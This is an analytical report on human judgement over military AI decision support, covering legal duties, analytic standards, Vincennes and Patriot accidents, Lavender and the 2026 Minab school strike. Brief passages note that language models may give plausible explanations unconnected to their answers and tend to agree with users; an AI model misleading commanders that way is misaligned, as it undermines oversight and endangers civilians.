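A provision of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closer than any other international text to requiring critical interpretation. States that endorse the declaration agree that they should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision isn't limited to weapons. Kahn and colleagues count nearly 60 endorsing countries as of October 2024. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it sets no test of whether training is sufficient. In an announcement carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, a Pentagon official presented it as a basis for common understanding and for exchanging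 best practices.

A UN group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its task was to formulate elements of an international instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding, and to report to a review conference in 2026. The group's provisional text of May 2025 included a duty to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. This wording is a draft, so it is not binding, and it applies to autonomous weapons, not to software that advises a person.

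Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, including decision support. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry published in 2022. Under one of them, "understanding", the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must provide the means for them to do so. Including outputs is useful because a person can know how a detector works in general and still misread a particular detection. Defence organisations must also name a senior officer responsible for AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, used version 1.1 of the publication, dated November 2024, in a 2026 comparison of allied policies.

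The Cove article compares the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the British phrase "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's wording, which combines judgement and care with clear human responsibility. It treats them as closely related because the same law of war underlies all three. Australia's own policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no standard for a commander faced with an AI recommendation.

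### What an analyst owes the reader

Analysts produce judgements for other people to use, so their duties concern what those people need to be told. American intelligence agencies, including the military ones, follow the 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, to express and explain uncertainty, and to separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions.

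The directive is older than today's language models but applies to them easily. Where the summary turned a resident's sighting of lorries in March into "military vehicles use the compound", an analyst who followed the standards would write something like, "One resident reported seeing lorries enter the compound in March. We have no images of them and are assuming that they were military." The reader can then see how little evidence there is. If a detector contributed to a judgement, it is one of the methods, and the analyst has to describe how well it works in such conditions.

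For the probability of an event or development, the directive provides a scale:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

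An analyst can't simply look up a model's confidence score in this table. As the earlier launcher example showed, a score of 0.9 can mean a probability of only about 8% where launchers are rare. An analyst who looked up 0.9 would write "very likely" when the right expression was "very unlikely". In the hypothetical region of 10,000 buildings, a building flagged only by the image detector was very unlikely to be military (15%), and a second flag from an independent radar detector made it likely (77%).

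The word "confidence" can also cause confusion. In the directive, an analyst's confidence is how well the sources and reasoning support a judgement, not how probable the event is. A person who has examined a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. A model's confidence score is meant as a probability, even though it is called "confidence". An analyst who writes "We assess with high confidence (0.87) that the object is a launcher" is treating a score that perhaps nobody has checked as a probability, and then presenting that probability as the strength of the evidence.

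Analysts training to this standard will find it harder to turn a flag, a base rate and a test report into a sentence that a commander will understand correctly than to memorise the table.

### Checking a target before an attack

The central legal duty of people who plan or approve strikes is to take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires them to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

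"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. If Maven holds last month's image of the barn and an operator can open it in twenty seconds, skipping that check would be hard to defend unless the launcher was about to fire. Waiting two days for a drone might not be feasible. Software can therefore raise what the law requires, because it makes more checks practicable. It can also leave less time for them, but the reason for the hurry matters. A commander can't control when an enemy will launch, but an army that aims for a thousand decisions an hour has chosen its own pace, and it is difficult to see why that should excuse anyone from a check that was otherwise possible.

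Under the protocol, attackers who are in doubt must also treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house or school isn't in military use. The Pentagon added a comparable presumption to its law-of-war manual in 2023. None of these rules sets a percentage threshold. A flag that is right 15% of the time justifies a closer look but not an attack. Even at 77%, nearly one flagged building in four is not military, and a lawyer would want to know what else the staff could have checked.

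Courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected excessive civilian harm. The same approach suits other targeting decisions. It protects a commander who was misled by good evidence, but gives much less protection to one who never asked for the staff's test results, which showed that the detector failed in snow.

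On that approach, a reasonable commander needs to know what the tool was built to recognise, how often its flags are wrong in similar conditions, how old its data is, and which facts it can't supply, such as who is inside a building. The commander doesn't need to understand the mathematics of a neural network. What the commander knows about the tool goes out of date when a supplier retrains or replaces the model. The Cove article suggests that Australia should repeat its legal review of decision-support software when this happens, and commanders have the same reason to ask for new test results.

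Plans and predictions are harder to judge because there is often nothing to check them against. Pfaff (2026) observes in *Fighting with Data* that trust then depends almost entirely on how well the output matches human experience, which can reinforce a commander's existing biases. Agreement between the output and what the commander already thought is therefore weak evidence that the commander took reasonable care, especially when the tool is a language model that tends to agree with its user.

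In a scenario from The Cove's article, an ally's model recommends a target at 2.47 in the morning with a score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise, and nobody has taught them a procedure. The article proposes five questions for the legal officer, starting with whether the unit can identify the target as lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That is the right first question, but thirty seconds allows only six seconds for each of the five. The questions could work only if the staff had settled most of the answers before the recommendation arrived.

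The paper also proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, the score, the model's name and a warning about its data, and that the commander acknowledge each one. This would ensure that the commander had heard the score of 0.94, but not that anyone had checked it. A third proposal is to require a second person to approve riskier strikes, which helps only if that person examines different evidence.

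In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows greater use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and summarised by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The 2018 publication behind the six-phase cycle is therefore no longer the latest version. The legal duty to check targets remains even if new doctrine changes who checks them and when.

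### An explanation, a log and a disclosure

Most of these rules call for transparency, which can mean at least three things. One is an explanation of the model, meant to help the person deciding. A detector might come with a heat map that highlights the parts of the picture that most affected its label. If the map highlights a shadow beside the object, the operator has a good reason to doubt the label. If it highlights the long tube on top, the operator learns why the model labelled the object a launcher, but a grain trailer with an unloading pipe might produce the same map. A language model's explanation is weaker still, because the model can write a plausible reason that had no part in producing its answer. Knowing how often the detector is wrong in that kind of terrain will often help more than either kind of explanation.

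A log of how people used the output helps investigators. It would record the model's version, the threshold, the image as it appeared on the screen, anything else the analyst opened, and who approved the result and when. None of this requires anyone to understand how the model works internally. Some of the records in the Senate committee's draft bill are of this kind. A log can show that someone approved a target after four seconds without opening the older image, but not what that person was thinking. It is also reviewed too late to protect the people who were in the building.

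Disclosure means telling the reader of a report that its writer used AI. The foreword to Pfaff's monograph ends with the note "This text was created with AI assistance", which does not show whether a model corrected the spelling or wrote the argument. An intelligence report needs a more specific disclosure: "A language model summarised 40 field reports. The analyst read the 12 that it cited and none of the others." The reader then knows that the other 28 may contain something important. Readers would soon learn nothing from a standard notice at the foot of every report, because it would appear whether or not the analyst had checked anything.

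A course on transparency should include different exercises for different jobs. Operators need practice with explanations, such as heat maps, of wrong outputs as well as right ones, or they will learn to find any explanation reassuring. Analysts need practice in writing disclosures that let a reader judge their work. Both need to leave a record that someone unfamiliar with the work could follow.

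### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

These duties assume that somebody can fairly answer for the result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias questioned this in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour well enough. A machine that learns from data acts on patterns that nobody wrote down, and its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias argued that if neither the maker nor the user has enough control, nobody can justly be blamed. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime that such a weapon committed. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible, so he held that armies should not use these weapons.

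Sparrow was writing about machines that act without further human approval. As Wood and colleagues warn, objections to one kind of military AI don't always apply to another. With decision support, a person approves the strike and so seems to be responsible for it, but a weaker form of the responsibility gap remains if that person has no practical way to discover that the recommendation is wrong.

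Much of this weaker argument depends on confusing a particular error with a rate of error. In the hypothetical region, anyone who had done the arithmetic could predict that about 495 of the 585 flags would be false, even though nobody could predict which ones. A commander who struck flagged buildings without further checks would be taking a known risk with other people's lives and could fairly be blamed for it. If nobody had measured the error rate, the commander could still have known that it was unmeasured.

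The argument is stronger when nobody could reasonably have known of a problem, such as when a supplier changes a model without telling the unit, or a model fails in a new way that good testing missed. Just Security gives a case involving autonomy in the weapon itself. A commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The drones then search for individual tanks and violate the law of war in the process. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility for the violation.

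Command responsibility is the usual reply to Matthias and Sparrow. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must prevent and suppress breaches by their subordinates and make sure that subordinates know their obligations. Commanders can be liable if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to expect one, and did not take the feasible steps to stop it.

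Command responsibility only partly answers the responsibility gap, because it covers breaches by human subordinates, not software. An operator who honestly mistakes a grain trailer for a launcher may have committed no crime, and in that case the commander has not failed to prevent one. The doctrine fits better if a commander learns that the targeting cell accepts every label within seconds, has reason to expect unlawful attacks as a result, and lets the practice continue.

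Other rules narrow the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. People who approve strikes answer for their own decisions. American military law can punish negligent dereliction of duty without a war crime. A state can also owe reparation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. However, a victim may still find that no particular person has to explain what happened.

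The two sides of this argument imply different training. If Matthias and Sparrow are right about a system, no course can give its operator control that the system doesn't allow, so the useful lesson is when not to use it. If command responsibility is the better guide, courses have to include commanders, because commanders decide how many targets a cell handles in an hour, whether it sees test results, and what happens when someone declines to approve. An operator can't correct those decisions.

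### The moral crumple zone

The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command". This rules out blaming the software but leaves open how to divide the blame between the operator and the chain of command. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest person. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, she wrote, the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

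One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed and made the accident worse. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. They made serious mistakes, but she stressed that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then handed over control at a very difficult moment.

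A few cases chosen to illustrate an idea can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere. The idea also doesn't excuse operators who have the image, the time and the authority to refuse, but approve without looking. It does suggest finding out how much control an operator had before blaming them. An operator who had 72 seconds, no access to the original image and a superior who expected agreement had little control over the outcome, even though the log records their approval. Much of the control lay with the people who set the pace, chose the threshold and designed the screen.

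Elish's argument also applies to the duty to certify training. Certification is meant to ensure that operators can exercise judgement, but after a bad strike, a commander or supplier could also cite the certificate as proof that the operator knew the system's limits and should have caught the error. If operators are taught to ask how old an image is, but nobody in their unit can find out in time, the training makes them easier to blame without making the strike any safer. Before certifying operators, an armed force should therefore test them at operational pace on the screen they will use, with some wrong recommendations mixed in. If well-trained operators still miss most of the errors, the force needs to change the pace or the screen.

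## Official investigations of air-defence accidents from 1988 to 2003

Decades before Maven, air-defence crews had a minute or less to decide whether to act on a computer's output. Two American systems that entered service in the 1980s, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, track aircraft and missiles by radar, help crews identify them and guide interceptor missiles towards them. In some modes, both can fire unless a person stops them. In 1988 an Aegis crew shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down one British jet and one American jet.

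### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. About seven minutes later two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes, which recorded each aircraft's position, altitude and speed second by second.

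Crews identify aircraft partly by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that an aircraft answers automatically with a code. Mode II codes are military, while airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III. In the table, times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 miles away, Mode III code 6760 | Mode III code 6675 |
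| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, climbing, Mode III only | Mode II code 1100, so a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles, climbing | "Iranian F-14" to headquarters; one officer says it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles, climbing | One operator recalls a descent starting between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, climbing | Correct altitudes at first, then reports of a descent |
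| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, 380 knots, climbing | Between 6,000 and 8,000 feet at launch, in several recollections; 445 knots in one |

Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key five seconds after 06:54.

The F-14 report probably began with a signal attributed to the wrong aircraft. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner on a separate IFF device as it left the runway, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved across the screen, but the device remained set to receive replies from the area around the airfield. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iran's F-14s, and that atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the ship's large screens.

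Nobody found a similar technical explanation for the altitude reports. The altitudes the captain heard were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out its details over an internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused range with altitude, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the facts to fit that belief. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the report and called the mistaken altitude reports by far the most puzzling error.

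A second look at a console would have shown that the coordinator on the USS Vincennes was wrong to report Iran Air Flight 655 as descending. The recorded altitude rose from 11,400 to 12,370 feet between 06:53:31 and the start of 06:54, so two readings fifteen seconds apart would have differed by about 500 feet. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had such a console in front of him but passed on the reports without checking them. The captain was giving most of his attention to the gunboats, and the large screens he was using couldn't show altitude. Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached their view independently.

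Much of the captain's other evidence was weak because its likelihood ratio was near 1, meaning that an airliner was about as likely to produce it as a hostile aircraft. The aircraft was flying towards the ship, as an airliner on that route would. It didn't answer warnings, but some went out on a military frequency and one addressed it as "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian distress frequency. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week used the Gulf, yet local instructions were to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, the regional commander, ordered a correction after the accident.

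The captain also had reason to fear an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, its fighters had flown during a naval battle in April, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited. However, an operator on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, looked at the aircraft's altitude and Mode III code and judged that it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. A shipmate recalled passing this on to the officer in charge of the frigate's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it.

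The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the altitude reports were unlikely to have determined the decision, because only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first false one and the order to fire. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been "pivotal". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. He also listed 16 grounds for the decision, and the supposed descent was only part of one of them, so the tapes can't show who was right.

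### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Later accounts sometimes credit Aegis with more than it did. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for CSET, that the system "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft ascending from launch". The tapes confirm that Aegis recorded the ascent, but not that it identified a civilian aircraft. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", and its radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Code 6760 was consistent with an airliner, but any aircraft can send a Mode III code. The only aircraft type in the system was the F-14 label that the crew had entered.

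Aegis displayed measurements, and the crew had to identify the aircraft from them. If Aegis had displayed "airliner", the crew would have overruled a correct identification. They needed to know that a steady climb along an air route with a Mode III code suggested an airliner, and that a single Mode II reading that never recurred was weak evidence against it.

### Patriot in the Iraq war

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004)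 states that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot's software applied its rules correctly, but the rules were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met the criteria when it began to descend. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The Patriot unit could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. Part of the unit's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw little of the wider air picture.

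The crew had completed their training, but the British board of inquiry found that this training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that it concentrated on generic threats instead of false alarms. The board also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. The crew could have asked what else would produce the same symbol, such as a friendly jet coming in to land with a broken transponder.

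The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, centred its review on the base rate. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many flights, a missing IFF reply proves little. If a missile never replies and one friendly aircraft in ten fails to, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 10, from 9 in 41,000 to 90 in 41,000, which is still only about 0.2%. A suspicious flight path would raise the odds further, but it would have to be very strong evidence to make a missile likely. The board found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war.

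After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the accidents.

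On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but the software was in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The Register (2004) reported that two Patriots hit an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The director either didn't know what the order would do or had forgotten under pressure. He had to interpret the system's mode as well as the symbol on the screen, and the precaution taken after the Tornado accident had made the mode harder to track.

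Hawley traces both accidents to earlier Army choices. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly jets. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft because the software handled ambiguous cases badly. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, however, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley argued for caution in 1992, without success. His account therefore supports his own warning, but the British and American inquiries also found that crews had learned to trust the software too much. An Army general described the crews' problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

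### Similar automation in the Army and the Navy

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the Army used Patriot and the Navy used Aegis. Crews of either system can identify aircraft themselves or let the software do it. They can have the software pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire unless somebody intervenes. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and critics of the Army's training said that it relied on rote drills instead of judgement. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying each aircraft, and Navy training stresses that equipment can fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the system and the Navy more on the human, and that neither approach prevented disaster.

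The evidence is thinner on the Navy than on the Army. The training manual quoted in the study dates from 1991, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty, but also tells crews to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. A Patriot crew that followed this rule would still have shot down the Tornado. The two systems also had different jobs, and a ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do. The comparison shows that organisations can use similar automation in very different ways, but it doesn't show which way is safer.

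The Patriot and Vincennes accidents together rule out "trust the system less" as a general lesson. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, and more doubt might have saved the Tornado. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles but acted on a wrong one, a mistake that more doubt about Aegis would have made more likely. This was not a clear case of algorithm aversion either, because nobody seems to have considered the altitude reading and dismissed it. They misread it, or listened to a colleague instead of looking. The crew also believed an IFF reading that belonged to a different aircraft, so a general rule to trust the equipment more would have failed them too.

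The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which makes sense for a system that can fire at a false track because someone readied a launcher. The Vincennes already had plenty of human involvement, but its crew lacked a habit of checking spoken reports against the instruments they were supposed to come from. The crew also lacked a large screen that showed altitude, and Crowe and Fogarty both recommended looking at ways to add such a display.

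### What an accident inquiry can establish

The Vincennes tapes let investigators check the crew's memories against a detailed record. The tapes even recorded which buttons operators pressed, including one officer's repeated attempts to assign and engage the target while the system repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as the wreckage fell. Several witnesses remembered the aircraft descending before it was hit, and the tapes showed that it had not. Investigators still couldn't recover what the captain and his air-defence adviser had done at their own consoles.

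Other gaps had more ordinary causes. Fogarty's team didn't have the airliner's flight recorder. The British inquiry took 12 months, partly because the United States supplied technical data in a format that British systems couldn't easily read, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. Its full report is classified.

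Inquiries are also poor at dividing blame, especially when an organisation investigates itself. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy, and Crowe assigned the main responsibility to Iran, although the report records that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the gunfight. Another copy of the file, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), shows that the Defense Secretary ordered Crist to withdraw an administrative censure. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the evidence of a mistake looked clear to people who already knew that the target was an American jet, and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

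An inquiry can't measure how often such errors happen, because it starts from one that did. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. Two aircraft out of 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. Both figures are correct, but neither is the rate at which crews misread the screen. Calculating that rate would require a count of the false tracks that crews recognised and ignored, which nobody has published. Hawley mentions close calls in 1991, but only as anecdotes. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, also examines the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020, but these cases also ended in disaster, so they don't help establish the rate.

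It is also uncertain whether better training would have prevented the accidents. Fogarty judged the Vincennes crew adequately trained, and they had completed three exercises on the rules for opening fire that May. He recommended live missile exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners. This is sensible because it would make crews practise holding fire, but one accident can't show that a crew with such practice would have acted differently. Finding out what training does requires comparing people who have had it with people who haven't. The British board's finding about delay is firmer, because it depends on how the software treats a changing flight path, which engineers can test.

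### From fixed rules to machine learning

Aegis and Patriot followed rules that people had written. One Aegis rule on the Vincennes labelled unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if they met conditions that included flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Anyone reading the rule can see that an Airbus at 13,000 feet and 380 knots doesn't meet it. The British board could likewise read Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles and judge them too broad. A neural network has no such list of rules to read, so its users depend more on test results.

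Several lessons from these accidents don't depend on how the software works. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles in Iraq, and a learned classifier would have faced the same base rate. The IFF reading on the Vincennes came from the wrong place, just as a detection on a modern map can come from an old image. People repeated one another's reports, lacked time and had practised more on threats than on false alarms. Hawley makes a similar point about newer automation, and adds that the human problems are often harder to fix than the technical ones.

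*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The missing altitude display and the broad Patriot criteria support this. But commanders changed how Patriot units operated within days of the Tornado's loss, and loading the missing IFF codes needed no redesign. Learned models may be harder to correct in the field. Patriot's programmers could narrow a rule and predict which aircraft it would no longer match. A supplier who retrains a model on pictures of landing jets, so that it stops mistaking them for missiles, has to test it on missiles again because it may now miss some that it used to detect.

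## Reports from Gaza and the Iran war

After the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, investigators could compare people's memories with recorded data, and governments published at least part of what they found. Little such evidence has come out of the wars in Gaza and Iran. The Pentagon has investigated the deadliest reported strike of the Iran war but hasn't released the findings, and most of what outsiders know about Israel's targeting software comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously.

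An unnamed official who has read an unpublished inquiry knows more about it than any outside expert. But readers can't see the document, and two newspapers with the same story may have spoken to the same official, so the second story may not be independent confirmation. Leaks are most useful for specific facts that other evidence could confirm, such as whether a building was on a target list. They are less reliable about causes, because a source may want to blame the software, a rival office or a superior. Like accident inquiries, they also can't show how often an error happens.

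### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations about military AI come from the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. By their account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026) summarizes the allegation in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writing that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

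According to +972, intelligence staff got that figure by checking several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. If so, they measured the share of flags that were right, which outsiders have never learned for Maven. Ninety per cent is far better than the 15% in the hypothetical region of 10,000 buildings. But if the rate held across 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and a 20-second check can reduce that number only if it looks for the most likely mistakes.

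Checking that the target is a man misses every man who was wrongly marked, such as one who shares a militant's name or now uses a militant's old phone. Suppose that 90 of 100 marked people are militants, all of them men, and that eight of the other ten are also men. The check removes the two women, but eight of the remaining 98 people are still wrongly marked, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 8%.

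The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said that it had no AI system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was one, that the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about what to call the software, but what officers did with its results matters more here. A log of what each officer opened, and for how long, could settle much of that question, but none is public.

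The Washington Post's December 2024 account focused instead on the thresholds that Israeli commanders accepted, including how many civilian deaths they would tolerate in an attack. The remedy depends on which problem mattered more. If it was hurried approvals, officers needed more time and a source of evidence other than the system's own file. If it was the thresholds, teaching officers to interpret outputs would do little, because an officer who fully understood the 10% error rate could still have approved the strike. Superiors had already decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, so the resulting deaths would not fall into a responsibility gap.

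### What is established about the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although the US government hasn't formally accepted responsibility. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report in March that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to one unnamed official. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, eight munitions experts who reviewed a video thought it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The closest thing to an official finding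 is testimony by Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said in the summer that he didn't think it was "us", and later said that a mistake or old intelligence was possible.

Nobody has a complete list of the dead. Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, a number that Iran's negotiators and footballers later used as a symbol. Other reports citing the same media give at least 175, or 182 (168 children and 14 adults). O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. The count with the clearest basis comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks deaths in conflicts. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Airwars spent months identifying victims from public material and confirmed the names of 157 people,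 123 of them children. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Outsiders may never establish the exact number, because Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and families feared punishment for talking.

### The old entry and the note that nobody saw

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each target has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the entry on the site in Minab. Accountability requires an identifiable person, but this source was not sure even which office was responsible.

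According to leaks to several outlets, the information about the site was years out of date, but the accounts differ on what the site was recorded as. One of the Washington Post's sources said that the Americans had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and couldn't tell whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes an entry for a naval facility. Analysts could catch an outdated label with a newer image, but they would have to check the coordinates to catch an error that sent a missile meant for the depot to the school.

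In 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but the people who develop targets never learned of it. The failure was therefore in the record, since at least one analyst had interpreted the site correctly but the finding was stored where the next user wouldn't look.

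The database involved dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

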